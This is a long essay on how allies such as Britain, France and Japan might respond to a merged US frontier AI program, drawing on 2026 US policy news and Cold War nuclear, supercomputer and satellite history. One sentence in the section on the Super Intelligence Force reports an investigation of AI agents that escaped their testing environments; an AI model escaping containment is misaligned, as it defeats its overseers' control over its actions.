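# How allied governments would respond to a single US frontier AI program

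## What a single US program would be, and the choices it would leave to allies

A consolidated US frontier AI program would be a single effort, run or directed by the federal government, that took in the leading American AI developers and barred or outpaced the rest. Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Several American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build them. No consolidated program exists as of December 2026, but researchers have argued for some years about whether the companies should merge under government control, and in 2026 politicians in Washington talked openly about the government owning part of them.

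Much of the argument concerns the United States and China. The UK, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU come up less often. These middle powers have real economic and technical weight but are well behind the two leaders in AI, and many of their firms and public services use American models. If the US government merged the country's AI developers, each of these governments would have to respond, and some of the possible responses would undo part of what the merger was meant to achieve.

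### Three forms a merger could take

Under state ownership, the US government would buy or requisition the developers and run them as a public body. It would then hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it. An ally that wanted access would have to negotiate with the US government, alongside talks about tariffs and military bases. The government would also acquire the developers' overseas subsidiaries, unless the host countries found a way to stop it.

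A merged public-private company would look more like an ordinary business. The developers would pool their staff, chips and weights in one corporation. The government would hold shares or board seats, and private investors would hold the rest. This probably leaves allies the most to bargain over, since a corporation can issue shares to foreigners and sign supply contracts with them, though Washington might not allow it.

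Washington could also put private firms under binding federal direction without taking ownership. The firms would keep their names and shareholders, while officials decided by license, order or contract who trained the largest models and who could use them. Strict regulation alone would not make this a consolidated program, because regulated firms still compete. Officials would also have to assign the work so that all the developers followed one plan. Outsiders would find this form hard to spot, since the government could impose it one order at a time. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models was a step of that kind, though it only restricted access and was far from a plan for the industry.

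### The case for merging, and the doubts

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the case for a single project. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Merging the competitors would mostly remove domestic racing pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because a competitor might get there first. Pooling their chips should also speed up the merged project and lengthen its lead over China. Going faster early could then allow the project to slow down later, between human-level and superintelligent AI, when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable. Security might also improve, because thieves would have fewer separate systems to attack and the project could draw on the government's best defenses.

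Hadshar and Davidson doubt most of this. Teams inside one project can race each other. Competition can also improve safety, because rival labs scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. And the government could restrain a race among American developers by regulating them, without merging them. China might respond to a single US project by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the American weights, while bureaucracy and a loss of independent sources of ideas slowed the US project. It would also be politically hard to pause a project sold to the public as the way to beat China, however large its lead. The security benefit is equally uncertain. Attackers would have fewer security systems to break, but a single project would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate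 companies had combined.

Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one place. They hold this view tentatively, and are more confident that nobody should feel sure merging would be good.

They also argue that a merger isn't inevitable. Rising training costs push toward fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose a frontier model costs 100 to train and the market for it is worth 250. Two developers could split that market, take in 125 each, and still make a profit. National security gives the government a reason to be involved, but it can do so through defense contracts and partnerships with several firms.

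For an ally, the most important part of the argument concerns access. Competing developers have a strong incentive to sell better systems sooner, to more people, for less money, and a single project would lack that incentive. Hadshar and Davidson consider letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But they point out that this arrangement would depend on policy, which a government can reverse more easily than a company can stop competing. British or Japanese customers would be relying on a policy made by a government they do not elect.

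The Forethought note hardly discusses allies as governments that make their own decisions. Hadshar and Davidson use "US" and "western" interchangeably. They list the absence of any other western AGI project among the effects of having a single one, and the speedup they expect would come from pooling all western computing power. But the US government can merge only the companies within its reach. Mistral builds its models in Paris, and Google DeepMind has an American parent but is headquartered in London. The claim that no other western project would remain therefore needs an argument about what France and Britain would do. Their question, what would follow if there were just one western project, already includes that assumption. Still, the note oddly counts allies as part of the West when their chips add to the lead over China, but as part of "the rest of the world" when the project stops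 selling its best systems.

### Where Washington stands in late 2026

Public ownership of AI companies became a subject of political debate in June 2026. On June 5, Donald Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in the companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the federal government to take a 50% stake. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that a government with that much control would also have a motive to make sure the companies never failed. Adam Thierer argued against government control more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, observing that every major technological revolution eventually brings similar calls. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,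 was suggesting a much smaller stake, with each leading AI company giving US sovereign funds 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times story that Moon (2026) relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake.

Interest in government stakes in private companies continued after the summer. In October, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) described progressives working out how they would use such stakes, with 2028 in mind. On November 1, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that the president was still interested in them.

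However, government stakes in AI companies would not by themselves merge the companies. A five percent stake is mostly a claim on profits. Even if a government owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, the two would still be competitors, though the government would certainly be better placed to combine them.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal AI effort, by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is linking the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into one platform for AI-assisted research. It signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies are cooperating on science but still compete over their own models.

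On September 29, 2026, Trump signed two documents. One was an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document plus signatures, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they left open the possibility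 of future laws. The accord itself creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to the reporting that Stan (2026) collected in *‘This is a start’*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. No European company signed either, and Stan (2026) adds in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that none was asked to. Google's signature presumably covers its London laboratory, which is a small early example of how an American arrangement can include a lab on allied soil without the ally taking part in the negotiations.

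The Super Intelligence Force most resembles an early version of a single US program. Trump named its leaders on October 4: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan reported that it has no statutory authority or budget. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

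The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, that Michael will build a system for labs to report incidents, and that the first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules.

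None of this is a consolidated program. The companies still compete, they keep their own weights and chips, and federal officials do not set their research plans. If anything, the accord is evidence against consolidation, since industry executives did so much to write it. An allied official might reasonably wonder what the 120 days will produce, given that an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official hold two of the Force's four leading posts. This is a reason for allies to have a plan ready, but it is poor evidence that a merger is coming.

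### Four choices for an ally

Suppose Washington did merge its developers. An allied government could end up in one of four positions.

- Absorption: the ally's firm, laboratory or staff comes under the control of the US program. Its government may never have decided anything. Engineers can take jobs in California, and an American parent may already own the laboratory. The usual legal defense is investment screening, a government's power to review, condition or block a foreign acquisition on security grounds. It helps most before a sale, and much less years afterward.
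- Partnership: the ally holds agreed rights in the program, which might mean guaranteed access, votes, staff posts or a share of the proceeds. Washington has to consent, so the ally needs something Washington wants. Designs for such membership vary a great deal in how much they would actually give the members.
- Exclusion: the ally has no part in the program and no assured access to its models. This need not mean that the service stops. The likelier result is dependence, with hospitals and banks still buying from the American program on terms that Washington can change whenever it likes.
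- A sovereign rival: the ally funds or protects a frontier developer outside US control, alone or with other governments. No American signature is necessary, though American chips may well be.

Most governments would presumably hedge, keeping their American access while paying for a weaker domestic alternative in case that access ended. Hedging is cheaper than building a true rival, and a domestic lab may give a government some standing when it asks Washington for a partnership. How useful the domestic model is would depend on how far it trails the American one. A model one year behind might keep a tax office or a hospital running quite well but be of little use against an attacker using the current frontier model.

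The four positions also differ in who decides. An ally can start a rival program or accept exclusion on its own, but partnership needs US agreement, and absorption may be largely over by the time ministers discuss it. A country can also occupy more than one position at once. Britain could lose a laboratory to the program, negotiate access to the program's models for its intelligence services, and leave its private companies with no guarantee of access.

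### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies faced a version of this problem long before AI. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes two fears that a state in an alliance has. Abandonment is the fear that its partner will leave the alliance or fail to help when needed. Entrapment is the fear that its partner will drag it into a conflict over interests it does not share, or shares only in part. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that binds itself closely to its partner has less reason to fear abandonment, but it also has less freedom to stay out of the partner's conflicts. If it keeps its distance, the partner may decide that it is not worth defending.

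The June 2026 order is the obvious AI example of abandonment, because a decision in Washington cut off users in friendly countries from American models. Any example of entrapment has to be hypothetical. In the Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that China might respond to an American merger by trying to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If Japan had joined the program, contributed researchers and hosted some of its data centers, it would then be tied to a crisis near its own waters over a project whose pace it had not set.

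Absorption and partnership therefore mainly reduce the risk of abandonment but somewhat increase the risk of entrapment, while building a sovereign rival reduces the risk of entrapment but makes abandonment more likely. A hedging government seeks a little protection against both. Snyder's account may not fully apply to AI, however. He thought abandonment was fairly unlikely in an alliance led by a superpower facing a single great opponent, because the superpower would defend its allies for its own sake. The United States had its own reasons to keep the Soviet army out of West Germany. Its reasons for supplying Germany with the best available model are commercial, and they would be weaker if a merged program had no competitors, so allies would probably worry more about abandonment in AI than they did in Cold War defense.

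### Why the allied response matters for safety

The safety case for merging depends on removing competitors. If Washington merges its developers, and several allied governments, afraid of losing access, jointly fund a laboratory that reaches the frontier, the program will have a competitor again, possibly one that is harder to manage. Congress can impose safety rules on OpenAI and Anthropic, which is why Hadshar and Davidson think the government could restrain a race between American companies without merging them. It can't impose rules on a laboratory that belongs to European states. Slowing that race would take an agreement between governments, one of which had recently shut the others out.

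In the arithmetic above, a second developer enters only if half the market covers its costs. But a government that fears being cut off may fund a laboratory at a loss, as governments do with armies. A merger could therefore lead to a competitor that the market would never have supported.

The competitor would create more pressure the closer it came to the American program. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the US has less reason to race China the larger its lead, and the same should hold for a lead over allies. A European laboratory two years behind would probably not cause the American program to skip any tests. But the laboratory would have its own reasons to cut corners, because it would be behind and ministers who had spent billions on it would want results.

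An allied rival could also have benefits. Hadshar and Davidson list the loss of outsiders with enough technical skill to expose wrongdoing among the dangers of a single project. A strong allied laboratory would be such an outsider, and as a second seller it would make it harder for the American program to ration its best systems. An allied rival might therefore make an American merger less bad in the eyes of anyone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's view that concentrated power is the main danger. But people who want the merger in order to end the race should fear such a laboratory, and should want Washington to offer allies terms good enough that they never build it.

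## The American nuclear monopoly: Britain, France and West Germany

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Three of its allies responded in different ways. Britain had contributed scientists to the American program, lost access to it after the war, and built its own bomb. France also built one, and later turned down an American offer of help on terms similar to those Britain had accepted. West Germany explored getting nuclear weapons, gave up the idea under American pressure, and relied on American protection.

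### The wartime merger

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in work on an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less enriched uranium than others had assumed. A government panel, the Maud Committee, reported in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and by September Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted its advice. According to the historian Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but British officials thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm.

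A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to bring to a merger. By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into their project. In 1941 Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had seen the opposite danger, that Britain would depend too much on the Americans. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy."

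The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Churchill and Roosevelt signed on August 19, required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb on a third party or telling a third party about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the program of work. Scientists on both sides would share their research fully, but exchanges about designing and running large plants required separate arrangements approved by the committee. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

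The agreement gave Britain a formal veto over the use of the weapon, and British scientists went to work in American laboratories, including 19 at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being developed. But the agreement was secret, and it contained no promise about sharing after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill tried to fill that gap with a note they agreed on at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. It provided for full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the note. After he died, American officials couldn't find their copy, which someone had apparently misfiled among a naval aide's papers.

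### How sharing ended

In November 1945, Harry Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months, Truman and Attlee disagreed about what it meant. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and Attlee wanted American help with them, arguing that Britain had earned it by giving up its own work during the war. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, later summarized the quarrel in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which also notes an American worry that Britain was too exposed to attack to be a good place for plutonium reactors.

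Congress then settled the question by law. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put atomic energy under civilian control originally allowed some exchange with other countries. While Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the wartime laboratory in Montreal. The bill's section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Truman signed the McMahon Act on August 1, 1946, and it took effect on January 1, 1947. Under the act, passing restricted data to another country, even an ally, could carry the death penalty. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

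Congress's atomic energy committee learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, after the law had passed. That June the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told an American diplomat of a feeling in London that Washington had not observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. According to a State Department telegram, the diplomat answered that the law left his government no choice. A president's private promise gave Britain little protection once legislators who had never seen it wrote a statute, and any ally negotiating a place in a consolidated AI program should probably take that into account.

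### The decision of January 1947

Attlee and five other ministers met on January 8, 1947, as a committee called GEN 163, and authorized research and development on atomic weapons in strict secrecy. The committee never met again. It did not include two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, who had argued at a meeting the previous October that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium enrichment plant. Bevin told the January meeting that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". His more famous remark, that Britain must have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", comes from an official's recollection on the BBC in 1982. Brown places it in January, but the British Academy's *Chronology* dates it to the October meeting, which is a better fit because ministers argued over cost there.

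The ministers had several motives. NATO was still two years away, and Attlee later recalled fearing that the Americans would retreat into isolation. The ministers also wanted Britain to remain a great power and hoped nuclear research would help industry recover. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022), an account by official historians, gives most weight to Britain's sense of vulnerability and its wish for independence, and adds that nobody could have justified the expense on economic grounds. Parliament learned of the program only in May 1948, from a minister's brief answer to a prearranged question.

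### What the returning scientists made possible

Britain exploded its first bomb on October 3, 1952, aboard a frigate off the Monte Bello Islands in Western Australia, less than six years after deciding to build one. William Penney led the design. He had joined Los Alamos in 1944 and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane, and his team followed the American plutonium bomb, Fat Man, as closely as they could. Klaus Fuchs, another Los Alamos veteran, did much of the nuclear physics. Scientists at the Montreal laboratory had worked out how to separate plutonium, using 20 milligrams from a spent American fuel rod, and British engineers scaled up their process. According to the UK government's historians, American officials knew that the returning scientists made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, and did not think it was in American interests to help.

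The British program struggled most in areas where no Briton had worked. The wartime mission had taken no part in making polonium, which the bomb needed to start its chain reaction, and the test team received less than a milligram of it, barely in time. The engineers also wanted to cool their plutonium reactors with helium, but most of the supply was American and the McMahon Act ruled out selling it for weapons work. This pushed them to use air, which was more dangerous because it feeds a fire, while helium is inert. One of the two reactors caught fire in October 1957, though other design choices also contributed to the accident.

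Britain was nearly bankrupt but could still fund its nuclear program. Between 1946 and 1953, the production organization spent £72 million, the research establishment almost £27 million and the weapons establishment more than £9.5 million. Together they spent about £15 million a year, compared with a defense budget of £600 million in 1948.

Britain's first atomic bomb was already outdated. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb on November 1, 1952, less than a month after the British test. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs a year later but had no aircraft that could carry them until 1955, when Britain had ten bombs.

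### American offers to buy Britain out

While the British program was under way, American officials tried to talk Britain out of it. The Independent reported on minutes from February 1949 in which a British general said that Dwight Eisenhower, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had offered Britain bombs in return for abandoning its program. The British refused.

That December, Carroll Wilson of the US Atomic Energy Commission suggested that key British and Canadian scientists join the American program, according to Arneson's record in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee to the British Secretary*. Wilson argued that they would contribute more there than by spending years at home building facilities the United States already had. He accepted that this would cut back British weapons work, but thought Britain's position would improve as the partners' combined strength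 grew. He offered these as ideas for discussion, not as a formal proposal.

The British made a counteroffer. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* described a plan under which the United States would make the bombs for all three countries for at least three years. Britain would suspend production but continue its research, receive full information, and store some of the bombs on its own soil. The exposure of Fuchs as a Soviet spy in February 1950 ended any small chance of agreement. The wartime merger had brought him to Los Alamos, where he passed secrets to the Soviet Union, so Americans had reason to distrust British security.

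By then Britain had also given up its best bargaining chip, its share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Under a 1946 arrangement it received half of the ore and accumulated more than it could use, while the American program ran short. In January 1948 Britain, the United States and Canada agreed on a new arrangement, the modus vivendi. Britain gave up most of the ore and its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, and gained exchanges of information in nine areas. Arneson later conceded that the Americans had been more restrictive in those exchanges than Britain would have liked.

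### The hydrogen bomb and the 1958 agreement

In July 1954 the British Cabinet agreed to make a hydrogen bomb as well. Churchill, back in office, argued that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence. Ministers feared both a Soviet attack and being dragged into an American war. The Chiefs of Staff had just warned them that the United States might strike the Soviet Union first. In Snyder's terms, Britain now wanted its own weapon out of fear of entrapment as well as abandonment. Brown writes that the hydrogen bomb seemed the only way to restrain the United States while deterring the Soviet Union.

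Britain's first hydrogen bomb test, on May 15, 1957, yielded 300 kilotons, less than a third of the target. A test on November 8 yielded 1.8 megatons. In between, on October 4, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts, and on October 24 Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the McMahon Act. Congress made the change the following June. The Mutual Defence Agreement, in force from August 4, 1958, allowed Britain and the United States to exchange nuclear weapons technology, materials and information.

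People who hope that a domestic AI laboratory would win their country a place in an American program could cite this as a success. Quinlan, a former top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, supports them in his *Introduction* to a collection of Cabinet papers on the bomb. He dates the American change of attitude to 1958, after the Pacific tests had shown that Britain was technically competent. But Eisenhower made his promise two weeks before the first fully successful test, and Brown gives more credit to Sputnik and to Macmillan's diplomacy. Sputnik and the British program probably both mattered, because Sputnik gave the Americans a reason to want help and the program gave Britain something worth pooling. Even so, Britain had waited nearly twelve years, and its program had not been enough without Sputnik.

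### Would Britain have built the bomb anyway?

There is a good case that exclusion caused the British bomb. A week after the McMahon Act took effect, ministers decided to build one, and Bevin explicitly objected to an American monopoly. UK government historians quote Margaret Gowing, the program's official historian, as saying that Britain had "no option" but to make its own deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one. The counteroffer reported by TIME may be the best evidence, because it shows that a British government was prepared to stop making bombs for some years in exchange for information and American bombs on British soil.

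However, much of the program predated the exclusion. Churchill's government had wanted a bomb in 1941. Attlee told ministers in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was one on another great city, and his atomic energy committee authorized a plutonium reactor that December, eight months before the McMahon Act. When Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he assumed everyone agreed Britain should make atomic bombs, nobody challenged him. Gowing also calls the British decision "something fundamental and almost instinctive" in *Independence and Deterrence*, based on a feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. Britain continued the program after NATO gave it a formal American guarantee in 1949.

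Britain would probably have built some kind of bomb anyway. Exclusion seems to have mattered more for the form of the program, since Britain might have left large-scale production to the United States for years if it had had full information and a stock of American weapons. Arneson lists Britain's decision to build its own plants among the reasons the wartime relationship had to change, so the British program also helped cause the exclusion that people use to explain it. An American offer of access might therefore not stop an ally that already wanted its own AI laboratory. Britain refused offers that would have left it without a weapons program, and its own proposal kept its researchers at work at home.

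### France

France was not part of the wartime partnership or the 1958 agreement, though several French scientists had worked in the Montreal laboratory and brought their knowledge home. France had an American guarantee through NATO, but French leaders doubted that it would hold in every crisis. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Washington had opposed the British and French attack on Egypt while the Soviet prime minister was threatening London and Paris with rockets. Macmillan responded by repairing relations with Washington, while the French continued work on their own weapon, which they tested in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960.

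In December 1962 the Kennedy administration canceled Skybolt, an American missile that Britain was counting on to keep its bombers useful. Macmillan met Kennedy in Nassau and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines. Britain would assign them to NATO but could take them back "if the supreme interests of the country required it." Kennedy offered France similar terms, and Charles de Gaulle publicly rejected them in January 1963. France had neither the submarines nor the warheads that Polaris required, and de Gaulle did not want the French deterrent tied to NATO or dependent on an American supplier.

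Some British ministers shared the worry. On December 31, 1962, Edward Heath told colleagues that the Skybolt affair and the Polaris purchase had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States", and that Washington might cancel the deal if the two governments disagreed strongly. The defense minister, Peter Thorneycroft, said Britain couldn't afford to develop a fallback from scratch. Britain bought Polaris anyway. Quinlan found no evidence that Washington ever used its nuclear help to extract cooperation on other issues, even Vietnam. He relied on British Cabinet papers and his own career, so he could have missed subtler forms of deference, but Heath's fear does seem to have been exaggerated.

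Going without American help made France's nuclear program slower and more expensive. Quinlan estimates that its nuclear forces almost always took several times the resources of Britain's, and France did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968, more than ten years after Britain. France left NATO's integrated command in 1966. The bomb gave it a sense of recovered independence, which the historians Badalassi and Gloriant call "partially illusory".

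### West Germany

West Germany also had the science and, by the 1960s, the money to build nuclear weapons. Konrad Adenauer's government had promised in 1954 not to make them on German soil, but it kept looking for other ways to get them. In 1957 and 1958 it discussed a joint weapons program with France and Italy, until de Gaulle returned to power and ended the talks.

Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* uses the West German case between 1954 and 1969 to argue that a protector may have to threaten to abandon an ally to stop it from building a bomb. Scholars commonly hold that a strong security guarantee stops an ally from wanting one, but an ally in danger wants both because it can never be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years. The protector therefore has to combine the threat with a promise to stay if the ally gives up its program. The threat works best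 on allies that depend most on the protector's army.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's argument largely convincing. West Germany had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons that its own soldiers could physically access, and it still wanted more. This was not unusual, since 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. But Miller thinks Gerzhoy does not make clear how much reassurance must accompany the threat.

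The Multilateral Force shows how hard that is to judge. The United States proposed a fleet of submarines and warships armed with Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. This would have given West Germany a part in nuclear defense without a bomb of its own. Britain opposed the plan, and Lyndon Johnson's administration dropped it in the mid-1960s. West German leaders then showed renewed interest in nuclear weapons, which Miller takes as a sign that the promise of shared control had been an important part of the reassurance. In 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies could at least discuss nuclear policy, and in 1969 West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

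American pressure explains more of the difference between France and West Germany than talent or money does. The Soviet army stood on West Germany's border and around West Berlin, so a threat to withdraw American troops was frightening. France lay behind West Germany, and the United States could hardly defend West Germany without protecting France too, so France could defy the United States at less risk. The legacy of the war also held West Germany back, because neither the Soviet Union nor West Germany's allies wanted a German bomb. Some West German scientists were also opposed. In 1957 eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, publicly opposed nuclear weapons for the West German army and refused to work on them.

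### How well the nuclear case fits AI

The nuclear case is better evidence of what excluded governments want than of what they could build in AI.

The McMahon Act could not take knowledge away from people who already had it, and a secret AI program would have the same problem with British or French researchers who left American laboratories for home. Their knowledge would go out of date much faster, though. Penney's British team could still use a 1945 design in 1952, whereas nobody would want to build a seven-year-old language model today. On the other hand, a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, while Fuchs could pass on only information, and the Soviet Union still had to build the plants.

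Cost would make it harder for one ally to build a rival program alone. The British bomb program cost roughly 0.1 percent of national income a year. The same share today would be around £3 billion, and the leading American AI developers each spend several times that. The nuclear powers could also stop building weapons once they had enough, while an AI laboratory has to pay for a new and usually more expensive model every time the frontier advances. A group of countries could afford this more easily, but they would have to agree on who controlled the result, and no European government managed to share a bomb with another.

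The comparison is weakest on commercial value. Bevin worried about industrial uses of atomic energy, but atomic bombs had no commercial market. American companies earn money from foreign users of their AI models, so a consolidated program would have a reason to keep supplying them that the Manhattan Project never had. An ally's own laboratory could also recover some of its costs by selling its models, although it would have to compete with a better American product while that product remained available. Losing access would also do harm much sooner, because an AI cutoff could disrupt thousands of British firms in a day, whereas the McMahon Act took no working service away from them. American refusals to supply civilian technology, such as computers and satellite launches, are a closer match here.

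A crude nuclear bomb was also more useful to an ally than a lagging AI model may be. Ten crude bombs could destroy ten cities, however many bombs the Americans had, and that was enough to make an enemy hesitate. A lagging model may be good enough for a hospital, but it would not deter an attacker with a better one. Being behind still bothered British ministers, and within two years of Britain's first nuclear test the Cabinet wanted the hydrogen bomb.

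## American refusals of computers and satellite launches, and what Europe built

From the 1960s to the 1990s, the United States led the world in large computers, satellite launches, satellite navigation and commercial satellites. All four had civilian users, as AI does. At different times the United States restricted what its allies could buy or kept sole control of a service they relied on. European governments and companies tried to replace all four American products. Their rocket, Ariane, and their navigation system, Galileo, worked. A French program to build computers failed to create an independent manufacturer. A French company also marketed satellites as free of controlled American parts, but the best-selling one turned out to contain some.

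### Supercomputers and the Plan Calcul

In 1964 the American company Control Data was bringing out the 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) wanted one. The CEA did civilian research but also designed France's nuclear weapons, and designing a hydrogen bomb takes an enormous amount of calculation. That April, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) committed the US government to opposing new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control.

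Secretary of State Dean Rusk was unsure whether this justified blocking two pending computer sales. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he pointed out that the policy also required officials to take "equally great pains" not to deny France things that would do little for its bomb. He thought the main issue was whether blocking the sales would slow the French program enough to justify interfering with trade, though he also worried that the United States would look like a major supplier to it. He postponed his recommendation.

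Washington refused the export license in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn 2013). In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA's civilian side could buy American supercomputers but its weapons division could not. The civilian side received a Control Data 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968. The embargo did not cut France off from large computers in general. By 1969 France had 148 of them, more than any country except the United States.

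The ban on computers for weapons work lasted much longer, although France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 without the banned machines. In 1975 the French were trying to buy a newer Control Data computer, the 7600, for their weapons designers. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Henry Kissinger that IBM had found out and was protesting, because officials had always told it that such sales were forbidden. They suggested approving one large computer and letting the French choose the manufacturer. They doubted that selling one computer would give Washington enough leverage to change French nuclear policy.

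Kissinger rejected the suggestion, but the next year *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended something similar, an exception for the 7600 or a comparable American machine. The French program was by then so advanced that a refusal might slow it slightly but would not stop it, and the French could improvise by linking several of their existing, less powerful American computers. Competition between American suppliers had helped keep the issue under discussion, since neither IBM nor Control Data wanted to lose a French order to the other. A consolidated AI program would have no domestic competitor to complain in this way.

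Charles de Gaulle's government had approved the Plan Calcul in July 1966, partly in response to the embargo and partly because General Electric had bought control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. Under the plan, the government arranged for smaller French manufacturers to merge into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and supported it with public money and orders.

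But CII was a poor answer to the embargo. Washington had refused France a supercomputer, while the Plan Calcul concentrated on medium-sized business machines. Mounier-Kuhn notes that plans for a very large computer, the P4, stayed vague. The most powerful machine CII developed, the Iris 80, was roughly equal to a mid-range IBM model. CII also began by selling a larger computer that it built under license from an American company, Scientific Data Systems. The CEA, which had the strongest reason to want a French supercomputer, bought American ones as soon as Washington allowed it.

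The government had hoped to create an ordinary industrial company that would support itself through sales. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the program's archives, the state instead became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1973 CII joined the German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips in a European venture, Unidata, but France withdrew two years later. In 1976 CII merged with Honeywell-Bull, the partly American-owned successor to the company whose sale had alarmed the French government in 1964.

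### Symphonie and Ariane

In 1964 the United States and its partners set up Intelsat, an international consortium, to run a single worldwide network of communications satellites. Votes depended on investment. The American member, Comsat, began with 61 percent of the votes, enough to block any proposal, while the European countries together had 30 percent. Most of the work also went to American companies. In the early 1970s the United States supplied about half of Intelsat's capital but received 92 percent of its spending. A presidential directive of September 1965 barred American agencies from giving other countries help that would significantly encourage them to develop their own satellite systems.

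France and West Germany merged their national satellite projects in June 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that the expected cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million in three years, and that the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The two governments had agreed to divide the contracts equally between French and German companies, and they repeatedly reshuffled the work to keep the shares even. They also failed to buy several subsystems from American manufacturers and had to develop their own.

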